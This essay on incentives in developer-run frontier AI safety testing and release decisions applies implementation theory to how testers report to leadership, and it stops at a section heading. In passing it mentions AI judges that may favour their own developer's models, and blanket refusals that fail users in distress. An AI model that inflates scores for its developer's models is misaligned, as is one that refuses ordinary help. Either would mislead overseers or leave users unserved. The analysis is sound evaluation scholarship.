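# Incentives in developer-run AI safety evaluations and release decisions

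## How AI developers test their own models and decide on release

Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before they release a new model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computer systems without human guidance. Outsiders do some of this testing, but the companies still do much of it themselves, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

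In a self-run evaluation, a developer designs and runs a safety test of its own model and reports the result. A release decision is the developer's choice to release the model fully, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. The same company runs the tests and makes the decision, and it earns money from the model only if it releases it. This incentive doesn't make the tests wrong, but anyone who reads a favourable result has to ask what the company would have reported and done if the result had been bad.

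Economists have studied procedures of this kind for decades in implementation theory, which concerns how someone who lacks a fact can set up a procedure that gets it from the people who know it and uses it to reach the right decision. In the standard version, the designer is a neutral outsider. An AI company's leaders, however, set the procedure, take part in it, and profit more from some outcomes than from others. Interactive implementation is the variant of the theory that covers such designers.

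### From a trained model to a release

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sealed-off computing environments. In the internal stage, employees use it for practical work, and in the external stage, customers get it. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review.

Developers set out the rules for such reviews in a safety framework, a published policy that links test results to safeguards and release. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies followed, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union later built on these documents, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) compared the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all of them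 included promises of safeguards and some form of accountability. Nine included capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must apply stronger protections, and nine included conditions for halting a release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, starts from a threat model, an account of how some ability could lead to severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Staff derive two thresholds from the threat model. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing risk, for instance by giving a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat. A model at the Critical threshold would create an unprecedented risk. OpenAI's own team then develops the tests or adopts them from elsewhere.

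Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, and staff decide in advance which scores would indicate that a model has crossed a threshold. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study by an outside party or red-teaming, in which experts attack the model or its safeguards to find weaknesses. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The group then recommends release, further evaluation, or different conditions.

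OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Some of this may soon change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was redrafting the framework that sets out these rules.

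Anthropic's process is similar. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, in-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues check for gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide what to deploy. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

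Employees and the public get different amounts of information about a developer's tests and risks. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the Risk Report unredacted, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. The public gets a system card, the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, use of the models inside the company, the tests behind its judgments about biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and safeguards. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update from OpenAI for two other models, also covers more everyday failings, such as invented facts, poor answers about mental health, and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

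Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, on a schedule separate from its model releases. The August *Risk Report* (2026) consists largely of numbered claims, with the support for each and a list of limitations. One claim is that the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning aims in the model that its makers did not intend, is low. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes that review.

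### Where commercial interest can enter

Anthropic acknowledges in its Responsible Scaling Policy that work on reducing risk can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Those priorities can matter even if nobody falsifies a result, because the procedures involve many judgment calls, and even honest judgments can be biased.

How safe a model appears depends partly on which test its developer chooses. Kumari writes that Anthropic, in a November 2026 paper, warned against evaluations that ask a model a single question and count how often it refuses. A model that refuses every question about suicide does very well on such a test, but may still fail a person in distress who needed a sympathetic answer. Another model may refuse at first and give way after several follow-up questions. The single-question test is cheap to run and easy to defend, and it would make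 both models look safer than they are.

Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out everything a model can do. OpenAI asks its testers to use the strongest settings, a variant of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). It still treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A low score may therefore reflect either a harmless model or rushed testing, and someone who sees only the score can't tell which. Underestimating a model's abilities also favors release, because if the automated scores stay below the threshold, the advisory group may recommend no further action before anybody asks for a deep dive. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared contain a commitment to full elicitation.

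The people who test a developer's models depend on that developer for their budget and their jobs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July; OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, the company's leadership decides how such a team is staffed and where it sits in the organization. Developers also increasingly use AI models to grade test results, and according to Kumari, Anthropic has cautioned that these automated judges may give higher scores to models from their own developer.

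Developers set their own thresholds, even under California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" as well as scores to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide this. There is a decent case for this flexibility, since the science is young and a rigid cutoff would flag some safe models and miss some dangerous ones. But developers exercise this judgment after they have seen the scores, when they also know what a launch is worth. They can still judge against their own interest. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI declared its Astra model the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and accepted that it would need stronger safeguards.

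Developers have even more discretion over what they report. OpenAI allows itself to redact or summarise results to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic also lists intellectual property among its grounds for redaction, though it promises to disclose that each redaction exists. Protecting trade secrets is legitimate, but it serves a commercial purpose, and outside readers cannot check whether a redacted paragraph contained a training method or an embarrassing result. Anthropic commits to an outside review of a Risk Report in two cases: when the Trust asks for one, or when the report both covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and omits so much that readers could not form their own view.

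Time is the most obvious of these pressures, because a model in testing brings in no customers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, there were reports around the time OpenAI issued its 2025 framework that it had considerably shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of preparedness at the time, responded that automation had helped it strike a good balance. That may well be true of the automated tests, but it is harder to believe of expert red-teaming, which depends on experts having enough time to do the work.

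In 2026 developers have become more willing to accept delays. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that frontier training runs should not continue without structured safety documentation, and Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). At both companies, though, the people who decide how long to delay also bear the resulting losses.

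### Two gaps in knowledge

A developer is made up of many people, and some may know that a model is dangerous while others do not. There are two gaps in knowledge, and they need different remedies.

The first information gap is inside the company, between leadership and the staff who test the model. A chief executive relies on a report from staff who may know things it leaves out, such as how hard they pushed the model, which odd results they set aside, and how confident they felt when they signed. They also have their own interests. Some hold shares and would like the launch to go ahead, some worry about being the person who held it up, and others may care more about the danger than their bosses do and overstate it. Leadership is the uninformed party here, and it designs the procedure by which staff report to it. The frameworks' provisions on dissent are part of that procedure. Anthropic,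 for example, lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, gives them more than one possible recipient, and promises to protect them from retaliation.

The second information gap is between the company and everyone else. Here leadership knows more than customers, regulators and the public do. This is awkward because the company also designs the procedure and chooses, within legal limits, what goes into the system card.

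Closing one gap does not by itself narrow the other. Even if staff tell their chief executive everything, she can still leave bad results out of the system card. A strict duty to publish is of little use if bad results never leave the test team.

### The vocabulary

A few terms from game theory help describe both situations exactly. The *state* is the fact that the designer does not know, which here is whether the model is safe or dangerous. A *social choice rule* lists the outcomes wanted in each state, for instance "full release if the model is safe, no release if it is dangerous". The *agents* are the informed parties whom the designer asks, such as test staff and red-teamers. A *mechanism* consists of the messages that agents may send and the rule that turns those messages into an outcome. A crude but complete mechanism is "the lead tester writes 'safe' or 'dangerous', and the model is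 released if she writes 'safe'".

An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only their own actions. A mechanism can have several, which can cause trouble. Suppose that two testers both know whether a model is dangerous, and both would hate to see a dangerous model released. Leadership asks each of them separately. If they agree, it follows their advice. If they disagree, it releases the model and makes both of them spend a month explaining the discrepancy. Telling the truth is an equilibrium, because a tester who expects her colleague to write "dangerous" about a dangerous model wants to write it too. But it is also an equilibrium for both to write "safe" about a dangerous model. A tester who expects her colleague to write "safe" can't stop the release by objecting, and she would have to spend a month explaining the disagreement.

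Requiring *full implementation* rules this out. A mechanism fully implements a social choice rule if, in every state, all its equilibria lead to a wanted outcome, so it isn't enough for honesty to work only when everyone expects it.

In the second equilibrium the testers are *pooling*, which means they send the same message in different states, so nobody can tell those states apart from the message. A company can also pool. If it would publish a reassuring system card whether its model was safe or dangerous, a reader who thought the model was 80 per cent likely to be safe before reading the card should still think it 80 per cent likely afterwards.

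### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. A model is safe with probability 0.8 and dangerous with probability 0.2. The developer earns 10 from a full release, 6 from a restricted release and 0 from holding the model back. If the model is dangerous, a full release does harm of 100 and a restricted release does harm of 20. The developer bears only a fraction λ of that harm, called the *harm share*. Lawsuits, lost customers and the consciences of the developer's leaders raise λ, while it is lower when the people harmed will never sue or nobody can trace the harm to a particular model.

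Society, in this example, counts the developer's earnings and the whole of the harm.

| Decision | Developer, safe model | Developer, dangerous model | Society, dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | 10 − 100λ | −90 |
| Restricted release | 6 | 6 − 20λ | −14 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone wants a safe model fully released, but society wants a dangerous one held back. When the developer knows its model is dangerous, its payoff is 10 − 100λ from full release, 6 − 20λ from restricted release, and 0 from holding the model back. It therefore releases the model fully when λ is below 0.05, releases it with restrictions when λ is between 0.05 and 0.30, and holds it back only when λ is above 0.30.

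Competition shifts these cutoffs. If being first to market raised the earnings from full release from 10 to 18, the developer would prefer full release up to λ = 0.15, three times the previous cutoff, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

*Commitment* means that a rule binds someone in advance, even when breaking it would later benefit them. The leaders of a developer with λ = 0.2 might announce, before testing, that they will hold back any model their staff find dangerous. If the staff then find a model dangerous, holding it back is worth 0 to the company and a restricted release is worth 6 − 20 × 0.2 = 2, so the leaders have a reason to break their word. Anyone who knew λ could have predicted this. The announcement is a commitment in the economist's sense only if something stops the leaders from breaking it.

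The harm share also determines how much the developer gains from testing. Without a test, the developer must make the same decision whether the model is safe or dangerous. Since the model is dangerous one time in five, full release is worth 10 − 20λ on average and restricted release is worth 6 − 4λ. A perfect test lets the developer release fully when the model is safe, which adds 0.8 × 10 = 8, and choose its best option when the model is dangerous. The value of the test, before subtracting its cost, is the difference between the total with the test and the better of the two averages without it.

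| λ | Choice without a test | Choice if the test shows danger | Developer's payoff without and with the test | Value of the test to the developer | Value of the test to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Full release | Full release | 9.2 and 9.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Full release | Restricted release | 6 and 8.4 | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| 1 | Restricted release | Hold | 2 and 8 | 6 | 6 |

At λ = 0.04, even a perfect, free test is worthless because the developer would release fully whatever the result. At λ = 1, the developer bears all the harm, so its interests match society's and the test is worth 6 to both. A low harm share thus weakens the developer's reason to test as well as its reason to hold back.

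The middle row is perhaps the most realistic. There the developer wants to know the truth, but much less than society would like. If the test cost 3 in staff time and delay, a developer with λ = 0.2 would skip it, even though society would gain 15.2 from it.

Developers also gain less than society does from putting more effort into a test. Suppose that light elicitation catches half of all dangerous models, thorough elicitation catches all of them, and neither produces false alarms. Moving from light to thorough elicitation is then worth 7.6 to society but only 1.2 to the developer. If the extra weeks cost the developer more than 1.2, it will stop at light elicitation, and when that misses a dangerous model, the developer can truthfully report that its testers found nothing.

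## What a designer who cannot commit can achieve

In the worked example, the developer was one person who ran a test and then knew the answer. In a real company, the chief executive has to get the answer from her testers, and then does whatever looks best to her. Baliga, Corchón and Sjöström (1997), in *The Theory of Implementation When the Planner Is a Player*, worked out when someone in her position can count on learning the truth. They started from the economist Eric Maskin's older theory, in which the designer can commit in advance.

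### The standard problem

In the standard problem, the designer, usually called the planner, commits to a mechanism before hearing from the agents and makes no further decisions. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, gives an example in which an energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. The authority wants a fuel that each consumer ranks first or second, which is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2.

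| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gas | Nuclear | Nuclear | Oil |
| 2 | Oil | Oil | Gas | Gas |
| 3 | Coal | Coal | Coal | Coal |
| 4 | Nuclear | Gas | Oil | Nuclear |

Simply asking Alice and Bob which state it is does not work. Suppose the authority chooses oil if both say "state 1", chooses gas if both say "state 2", and flips a coin between the two if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always says "state 2", while Bob prefers oil in both states, so he always says "state 1". They always disagree, so the authority flips a coin every time.

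A less obvious mechanism does work. Alice chooses Top or Bottom, and Bob chooses Left or Right. Top and Left give oil, Top and Right coal, Bottom and Left nuclear power, and Bottom and Right gas. In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, and Alice then prefers Top, so they get oil. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob then prefers Right, so they get gas.

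This mechanism relies on coal and nuclear power, which the authority wants in neither state. If Alice and Bob played Top and Right, the authority would have to deliver coal. An authority that could change its mind would choose oil or gas instead, and Alice and Bob would then no longer face the choices that made them reveal the state.

A rule for choosing outcomes is *Maskin monotonic* if, whenever it chooses outcome *a* in one state, it also chooses *a* in every other state where *a* has not fallen relative to any other outcome in anyone's ranking. In the energy example, Alice ranks oil above coal and nuclear power in state 1 but below both in state 2, so a monotonic rule that chooses oil in state 1 need not choose it in state 2.

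Maskin shows that no mechanism can implement a rule that lacks this property. Suppose that some messages lead to *a* in equilibrium in one state. Then each agent likes *a* at least as much as any outcome he could reach by changing only his own message. If *a* has not fallen in anyone's ranking in another state, this is still true there, so the same messages are still an equilibrium and lead to *a*, whether or not the planner wants it.

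The converse nearly holds. *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin, 1999) proved that with three or more agents, a planner can implement any monotonic rule that also satisfies *no veto power*, which means the rule selects an outcome whenever all the agents, or all but one, rank it top. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjöström, 2002) sets out a mechanism that does this, in which each agent names an outcome, a state and a whole number.

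- If they all name the same state and the same outcome, and the planner wants that outcome in that state, they get it.
- If one agent disagrees with all the others, he gets the outcome he names, provided that he would not prefer it to theirs if they were telling the truth. If he would prefer it, the others' outcome stands.
- In every other case, the numbers determine a winner, who gets whatever he names.

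A lone objector can show that the others are lying by asking for something he would want only if they were. But the planner may not want the outcome he asks for in any state, and the contest of numbers may leave everyone except the winner with nothing. If she were free to reconsider, she might prefer to "tear up" the mechanism, as Maskin and Sjöström put it.

*Credible Implementation* (Corchón, Chakravorti and Wilkie, 1993) criticises the whole implementation literature for relying on rewards and punishments for unexpected behaviour when the designer generally has no interest in carrying them out. The earlier mechanism for two testers has the same flaw. It punished disagreement by releasing the model, but a chief executive who has just read one report marked "dangerous" would probably not release the model just to punish the testers for disagreeing.

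### Replacing the mechanism with talk

Baliga and colleagues study a planner who cannot commit. At least three agents, who all know the state, send her messages at the same time. The messages are *cheap talk*, meaning they have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. The planner then chooses the outcome that maximizes her expected utility, given what she believes after hearing them.

U(*a*, θ) is the designer's utility from outcome *a* in state θ, and *p*(θ) is the probability she gives to that state beforehand. The social choice rule F(θ) consists of the outcomes with the highest U(*a*, θ), which are the ones she would choose if she knew the state.

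Two sets of outcomes describe how she responds when she knows only that the state is in some set T. BR(T) contains every outcome that is best for her under some belief that rules out all states outside T. B(T) contains only the outcomes that are best for her when she rules out those states and keeps her original odds among the states in T.

In the running example with a harm share of λ = 0.2, full release is worth 10 − 20*q* to the company, restricted release 6 − 4*q*, and holding the model back 0, where *q* is the probability that leadership gives to the model being dangerous. Full release is best up to *q* = 0.25, and restricted release from there on. If T contains both states, BR(T) therefore consists of full and restricted release. B(T) consists of full release alone, because leadership starts from *q* = 0.2.

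A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* is a plan for each agent, saying what he sends in each state, and a plan for the planner, saying how she responds, that together meet three conditions:

1. In every state, no agent can get an outcome he prefers by changing only his own message.
2. When the planner hears messages that the agents do send in equilibrium, she works out the set T of states they could have come from and chooses an outcome in B(T).
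3. When she hears messages that the agents never send in equilibrium, she chooses an outcome that is best under some belief or other.

The equilibrium is *separating* if she always ends up knowing the state, and pooling if she sometimes does not.

With at least three agents, there is always an honest equilibrium, in which everyone reports the true state and the planner ignores a lone dissenter. Nobody can then change the outcome by lying alone. But there is also always an uninformative equilibrium, which makes full implementation almost impossible.

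**Theorem 1.** The planner can implement F in perfect Bayesian equilibrium only if some single outcome is optimal for her in every state.

To prove this, suppose each agent sends the same message in every state. The planner learns nothing from the messages and chooses *a*, the best outcome given her original odds. If she receives any other messages, she keeps those odds, which the third condition allows, and again chooses *a*. No agent can affect the outcome, so none has a reason to send a different message. This is therefore an equilibrium, and full implementation requires *a* to be optimal in every state.

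A developer with λ below 0.05 meets this condition, but only because it would release the model fully in both states. With a higher λ, leadership prefers different release decisions in the two states and can end up in an equilibrium where its staff's reports are useless.

Economists don't usually accept that leadership could avoid this by telling everyone to be honest, and *Interactive Implementation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1999) explains why. That solution assumes a planner can pick the equilibrium. If she could, she could just ask the agents to name an outcome and do what all, or all but one, of them say. Everyone naming the right outcome is an equilibrium of that procedure, but so is everyone naming the same wrong one.

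### When a warning is believable

Baliga and colleagues use an idea from Farrell's *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993) to rule out the uninformative equilibria. A listener who shares the speaker's language can understand an unexpected message, but she still has to decide whether to believe it. Farrell argues that she should believe a claim that the state lies in some set if the speaker would gain from being believed when the state is in that set and not otherwise.

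With several agents, the listener can also use what the others have said. Suppose that an agent's colleagues have sent their usual messages, which leave some set of states open, and that he unexpectedly claims that the state is in T′, a smaller set within it. His objection is *BR-reliable* if both of the following are true:

- In every state in T′, he strictly prefers every outcome in BR(T′) to the outcome he would get by sending his usual message.
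- In every other state that his colleagues leave open, he likes the usual outcome at least as much as every outcome in BR(T′).

That is, the agent wants to give the warning if it is true and has no reason to give it if it is false. A *B-reliable* objection is defined the same way, with B(T′) in place of BR(T′). This condition is easier to satisfy because the agent has to consider only the planner's responses under her original odds. The two definitions are equivalent if T′ contains a single state, as it must when there are only two states.

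An equilibrium is an FGP equilibrium (named after Farrell, Grossman and Perry) if nobody has a B-reliable objection, and a weak FGP equilibrium if nobody has a BR-reliable objection. The honest equilibrium always meets both conditions, because each agent's colleagues have already revealed the state, leaving nothing to object about.

An example with three states shows that whether the planner can believe one agent can depend on what his colleagues reveal. The planner prefers outcome *a* in state 1, *b* in state 2 and *c* in state 3, and she chooses a compromise, *d*, if she thinks that states 1 and 2 are equally likely and state 3 is impossible. One of the three agents prefers *b* to *d* in states 2 and 3, but *d* to *b* in state 1. Suppose first that all three agents reveal whether the state is 3 but don't distinguish between 1 and 2. If this agent then objects that the state is 2, the planner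 can believe him, because his colleagues have ruled out state 3 and he would not want *b* in state 1. If his colleagues instead say nothing informative, the planner can't rely on the same objection, because the state might be 3 and he might be lying to get *b*.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to unexpected messages in this way. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, had pairs of subjects play 20 rounds in which a sender knew which of two types he was and a receiver had to act on his message. A sender who revealed his type earned 20. In one game, both types would earn 30 if the receiver accepted a message that amounted to "I won't tell you". In another, that message would earn one type 50 and the other only 10, so the receiver could guess who was sending it. Senders revealed their types more often in the games where theory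 predicted that no credible message could upset honest revelation, and receivers seemed to understand why senders deviated.

This supports the idea that listeners think about a speaker's motives, but Lai and Lim studied a single sender whose messages hide information, while a chief executive needs messages that reveal it. Their result also suggests a reason to have more than one tester. A lone tester may gain from withholding what he found, but with three honest testers, the others have already revealed it.

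### The necessary and sufficient condition

Baliga and colleagues use a *deception* to describe what agents withhold. For each agent *i* and state θ, let δᵢ(θ) be the set of states in which he sends the same message as in θ. The intersection of these sets across all agents, δ(θ), contains the states that the planner cannot tell apart from θ after hearing everyone. The intersection without agent *i*'s set, δ₋ᵢ(θ), contains the states that the other agents' messages do not rule out.

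A deception can be part of an equilibrium only if it is *incentive compatible*, which imposes two requirements. First, if only one agent's message separates two states, he must like the resulting outcome at least as much as the one he would get by reporting the other state. Second, if the agents' reports contradict each other in a way that doesn't reveal who has deviated, the planner must have a response that is best for her under some belief and that doesn't benefit any of the agents who might have deviated.

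F is *weakly reliably monotonic* if some agent can always object to a harmful deception. More exactly, the condition applies to any incentive-compatible deception that leads, in some state θ, to an outcome that is not optimal for the planner in every state in δ(θ). For each such deception, there must be an agent *i*, a state θ′ and a set T′ within δ₋ᵢ(θ′) such that the agent strictly prefers every outcome in BR(T′) to the outcome under the deception when the state is in T′, and never prefers any of them when the state is elsewhere in δ₋ᵢ(θ′). Replacing BR(T′) with B(T′) gives *reliable monotonicity*.

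**Theorem 2.** The planner can implement F in weak FGP equilibrium if and only if F is weakly reliably monotonic.

**Theorem 3.** The planner can implement F in FGP equilibrium if and only if F is reliably monotonic.

The condition in Theorem 2 is necessary because, for any incentive-compatible deception with a bad outcome, Baliga and colleagues construct a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the agents practise exactly that deception. If the planner can implement F, this equilibrium must fail the test, so some agent has a BR-reliable objection. The condition is sufficient because the honest equilibrium always exists and any bad equilibrium would fail the test. A bad equilibrium would involve an incentive-compatible deception, and weak reliable monotonicity implies that some agent has a reliable objection to it. The proof of Theorem 3 is similar.

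The condition nearly restates the goal, since it requires a reliable objection wherever one would be needed. It is still useful because it involves only people's preferences and the planner's prior beliefs, so leadership could in principle check it without trying every possible form of staff report.

### Neither easier nor harder than Maskin's version

Baliga and colleagues show that a planner who cannot commit sometimes, but not always, achieves less than one who can. In their examples, people trade goods and the planner wants the outcome that a competitive market would reach.

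In Example 1 there are two states, and the market rule is Maskin monotonic. If the agents reveal nothing, the planner chooses a compromise. The first agent prefers one state's market outcome to the compromise whichever state is true, so the planner should not believe him when he claims that state is the true one. The second agent has no reason to make that claim. The argument for the other state is symmetric, so no agent has a credible objection and the pooling equilibrium survives. A planner who could commit would solve this by offering the first agent a third outcome that he would want only if he were telling the truth. Without commitment, the offer works only if she would want to carry it out.

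The same thing can happen in a company. A tester might always want to delay a release, but be willing to give up his bonus for a delay only if the model were dangerous. If the chief executive could bind herself, she might promise that anyone who objects to a reassuring consensus will get a delay and lose his bonus. The tester would then object only if the model were dangerous, so she could believe him. But if she can't bind herself, she won't want to punish him once she believes his warning. He can predict that he will keep his bonus, so he would object to every model, and she would learn nothing from his objections.

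In Example 2 the market rule is not Maskin monotonic, so no mechanism implements it in the standard sense, but a planner without commitment can implement it because she knows which equilibrium the agents are playing. If the agents report the same state whatever the true state is, a fixed mechanism would always deliver the outcome for the reported state. The planner knows that these reports carry no information, so she chooses the compromise instead. The first agent prefers the right outcome to the compromise in only one of the two states, so his objection is reliable.

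In a company version of Example 2, a chief executive with λ = 0.4 wants full release if the model is safe and no release if it is dangerous, and she chooses restricted release if she learns nothing. Her head of sales always likes full release best, but if the model is dangerous he likes restricted release least, because it brings lawsuits without much revenue. If nobody else's ranking changes between the states, full release never falls in anyone's ranking, so Maskin's theorem rules out implementation. But the chief executive would restrict the release if nobody told her anything, and the head of sales prefers no release to a restricted one only when the model is dangerous, so she can believe his warning.

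In Example 4, Baliga and colleagues construct a Maskin monotonic rule that fails whatever the planner's utility function is, as long as the rule gives her favourite outcome in each state, so failure doesn't require the particular taste for compromise she has in Example 1. There are four states, because each of the two agents has two possible sets of preferences. To break complete pooling, one agent has to reveal his own preferences, which leads the planner to choose a new compromise that the other agent must then be able to break. These requirements conflict because any compromise that would let the second agent object gives the first agent a bundle of goods at which his two possible sets of preferences agree, so he could not have made his own objection reliably. A planner can therefore fail to learn the truth even when each piece of it is known to someone who cares about the outcome.

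### Testers and their chief executive

Suppose three testers all know whether a model is dangerous. How their chief executive would use this information depends on her company's harm share.

| Harm share λ | If she learns nothing | If she believes the model is safe | If she believes it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Full release | Full release | Full release |
| 0.2 | Full release | Full release | Restricted release |
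| 0.4 | Restricted release | Full release | Hold |

When λ = 0.4, the designer wants the same decisions as society. Suppose the testers write "no major concerns" about every model. She learns nothing from these reports and restricts every release. Now suppose a tester writes that a model is dangerous. If she believes him, she will hold it back. If he prefers holding a model back to restricted release only when it is dangerous, he would not write this about a safe model. His warning is therefore reliable, so writing "no major concerns" about every model cannot be an FGP equilibrium.

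A tester who always wants more time would rather hold a model than give it a restricted release, whether or not it is dangerous, so he would give the same warning about every model if the warning worked. A tester who always wants as much release as possible would never warn, and he would call every model safe if that could lift the restrictions. If all three testers are of these kinds, the chief executive has no reason to believe any surprise message, and the uninformative equilibrium survives. Honest reporting is still an equilibrium, but three people who share an office and an interest in the launch could easily settle on the uninformative one.

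One tester with the right preferences is enough, because an equilibrium fails as soon as anyone has a reliable objection. Leadership therefore has a reason to include testers who neither hold shares in the company nor oppose releases in general.

Whether a tester's warning is reliable also depends on how much of the harm the chief executive bears. Suppose a cautious tester prefers restricted to full release even when a model is safe, but wants to hold it back only when it is dangerous. With λ = 0.4, his warning changes her decision from restricted release to holding, which he wants only if the warning is true, so she can believe him. With λ = 0.2, she bears less of the harm, and his warning changes her decision from full to restricted release. He wants that change whether or not the model is dangerous, so she can't rely on his warning.

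### Learning the truth does not change the designer's aims

The theory's most important limit is that it defines F as the planner's own optimum. She implements that optimum, but the theorems do not guarantee that it is good.

Suppose again that λ = 0.2, but that all three testers share society's preferences. A warning then leads to restricted release, which the testers prefer to full release only if the model is dangerous. Their warnings are therefore reliable, so the chief executive learns the truth in every FGP equilibrium and gets what she wants in both states. This is a complete success by the standards of implementation theory, but she still releases dangerous models with restrictions, while society wants them held back.

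A truthful report raises society's expected payoff by 15.2, from −10 to 5.2, the same gain as from the perfect test in the worked example. Holding back every dangerous model would raise the payoff to 8, but no report can produce the remaining 2.8, because at λ = 0.2 holding is not the best response to any belief about the model. This would still be true if the testers were unanimous, presented better evidence, or exaggerated.

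Knowledge can change a leader's incentives. A chief executive with a written warning on file may face more serious lawsuits after an accident than one who honestly didn't know. Suppose that such a warning raises λ from 0.2 to 0.35. She would then hold the dangerous model back, because restricted release would be worth 6 − 20 × 0.35 = −1 to the company. Honest reporting can improve decisions in this way, but the same effect can make leaders avoid the information. If a company's harm share is 0.04 without a warning and 0.35 with one, its leaders would do better not to ask, because full release in ignorance is worth 9.2 on average and learning the truth is worth only 8.

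Baliga and colleagues mention in closing that a planner might adopt a "constitution" that rules out some outcomes. That could change what she does once she learns the truth, but it requires some power to commit.

### How well the assumptions fit a company

The theory assumes at least three agents who all know the state. Test teams usually divide up the work, so only one person may know that the biology safeguards fail. The honest equilibrium depends on the planner ignoring a lone dissenter, which would be a bad policy if each tester had found something different. If only two testers are informed and they disagree, leadership may not be able to tell which one is lying.

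Even specialists are often unsure whether a model is dangerous, but Baliga and colleagues leave open what a planner can achieve when her agents have incomplete information. Glazer and Rubinstein's *Motives and Implementation* (1998) studies experts who receive only noisy signals about which public decision is best. This describes red-teaming better than an assumption of complete information does.

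Leadership also has to know what its testers want. Suppose a chief executive with λ = 0.4 thinks that, with probability *x*, a tester warns about every model, and that otherwise he warns only about dangerous ones. After a warning, the probability that the model is dangerous is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*x*). She prefers holding the model to restricted release only if this probability is above 0.75, so *x* must be below one in twelve. With λ = 0.2, a probability of 0.25 is enough to move her from full to restricted release, and *x* can be as high as three in four. A small doubt about a tester's motives can therefore stop leadership from holding a model, even if it would hold one that it knew to be dangerous.

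In the theory, sending a message takes no effort and carries no penalty, but in a company a warning takes work and a tester may lose his job over it. Some burden can make warnings more believable. Take the tester who always wants more time, again with λ = 0.4, and suppose that a hold is worth 5 to him if the model is dangerous and 1 if it is safe. If warning carries no burden, he warns about every model. If a warning lowers his payoff by 2, for instance because he has to write up his evidence over a weekend, he warns only when the model is dangerous, so his warning becomes believable. If it lowers his payoff by 6 because managers retaliate, he never warns, and neither does a more impartial colleague who also values the hold at 5. Baliga and colleagues note that it may well be in the planner's interest to attach such a burden to messages. This is a reason for a company to require documented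 warnings while protecting the people who write them, as Anthropic promises to do for staff who report breaches of its policy.

The theory also implicitly assumes that the planner can commit to acting after one round of messages, although she would often like to ask a follow-up question. *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2006) shows that the freedom to ask one can hurt her. In one of its examples, a sender has three equally likely types. If he says nothing useful, the receiver takes a safe action that gives every type a payoff of 1. Types A and B would each gain by saying "I am A or B", since the receiver would then take an action that gives them 2. Type C would get −1 from that action, so he has no reason to lie and the receiver can believe the claim.

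If the receiver can ask "which one?", types A and B would willingly answer, because she would then choose an action that gives them 4. But type C could pretend to be A and get 3. That gives him a reason to make the original claim too, so the receiver can't believe it and again learns nothing. She would be better off if she could promise not to ask. Follow-up questions don't always backfire, and in another of their examples they draw out more information. But a chief executive can always call another meeting, and a tester who is willing to raise a general concern may keep quiet if he expects her to press for the details.

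## What changes when the designer is bound by rules and still takes part

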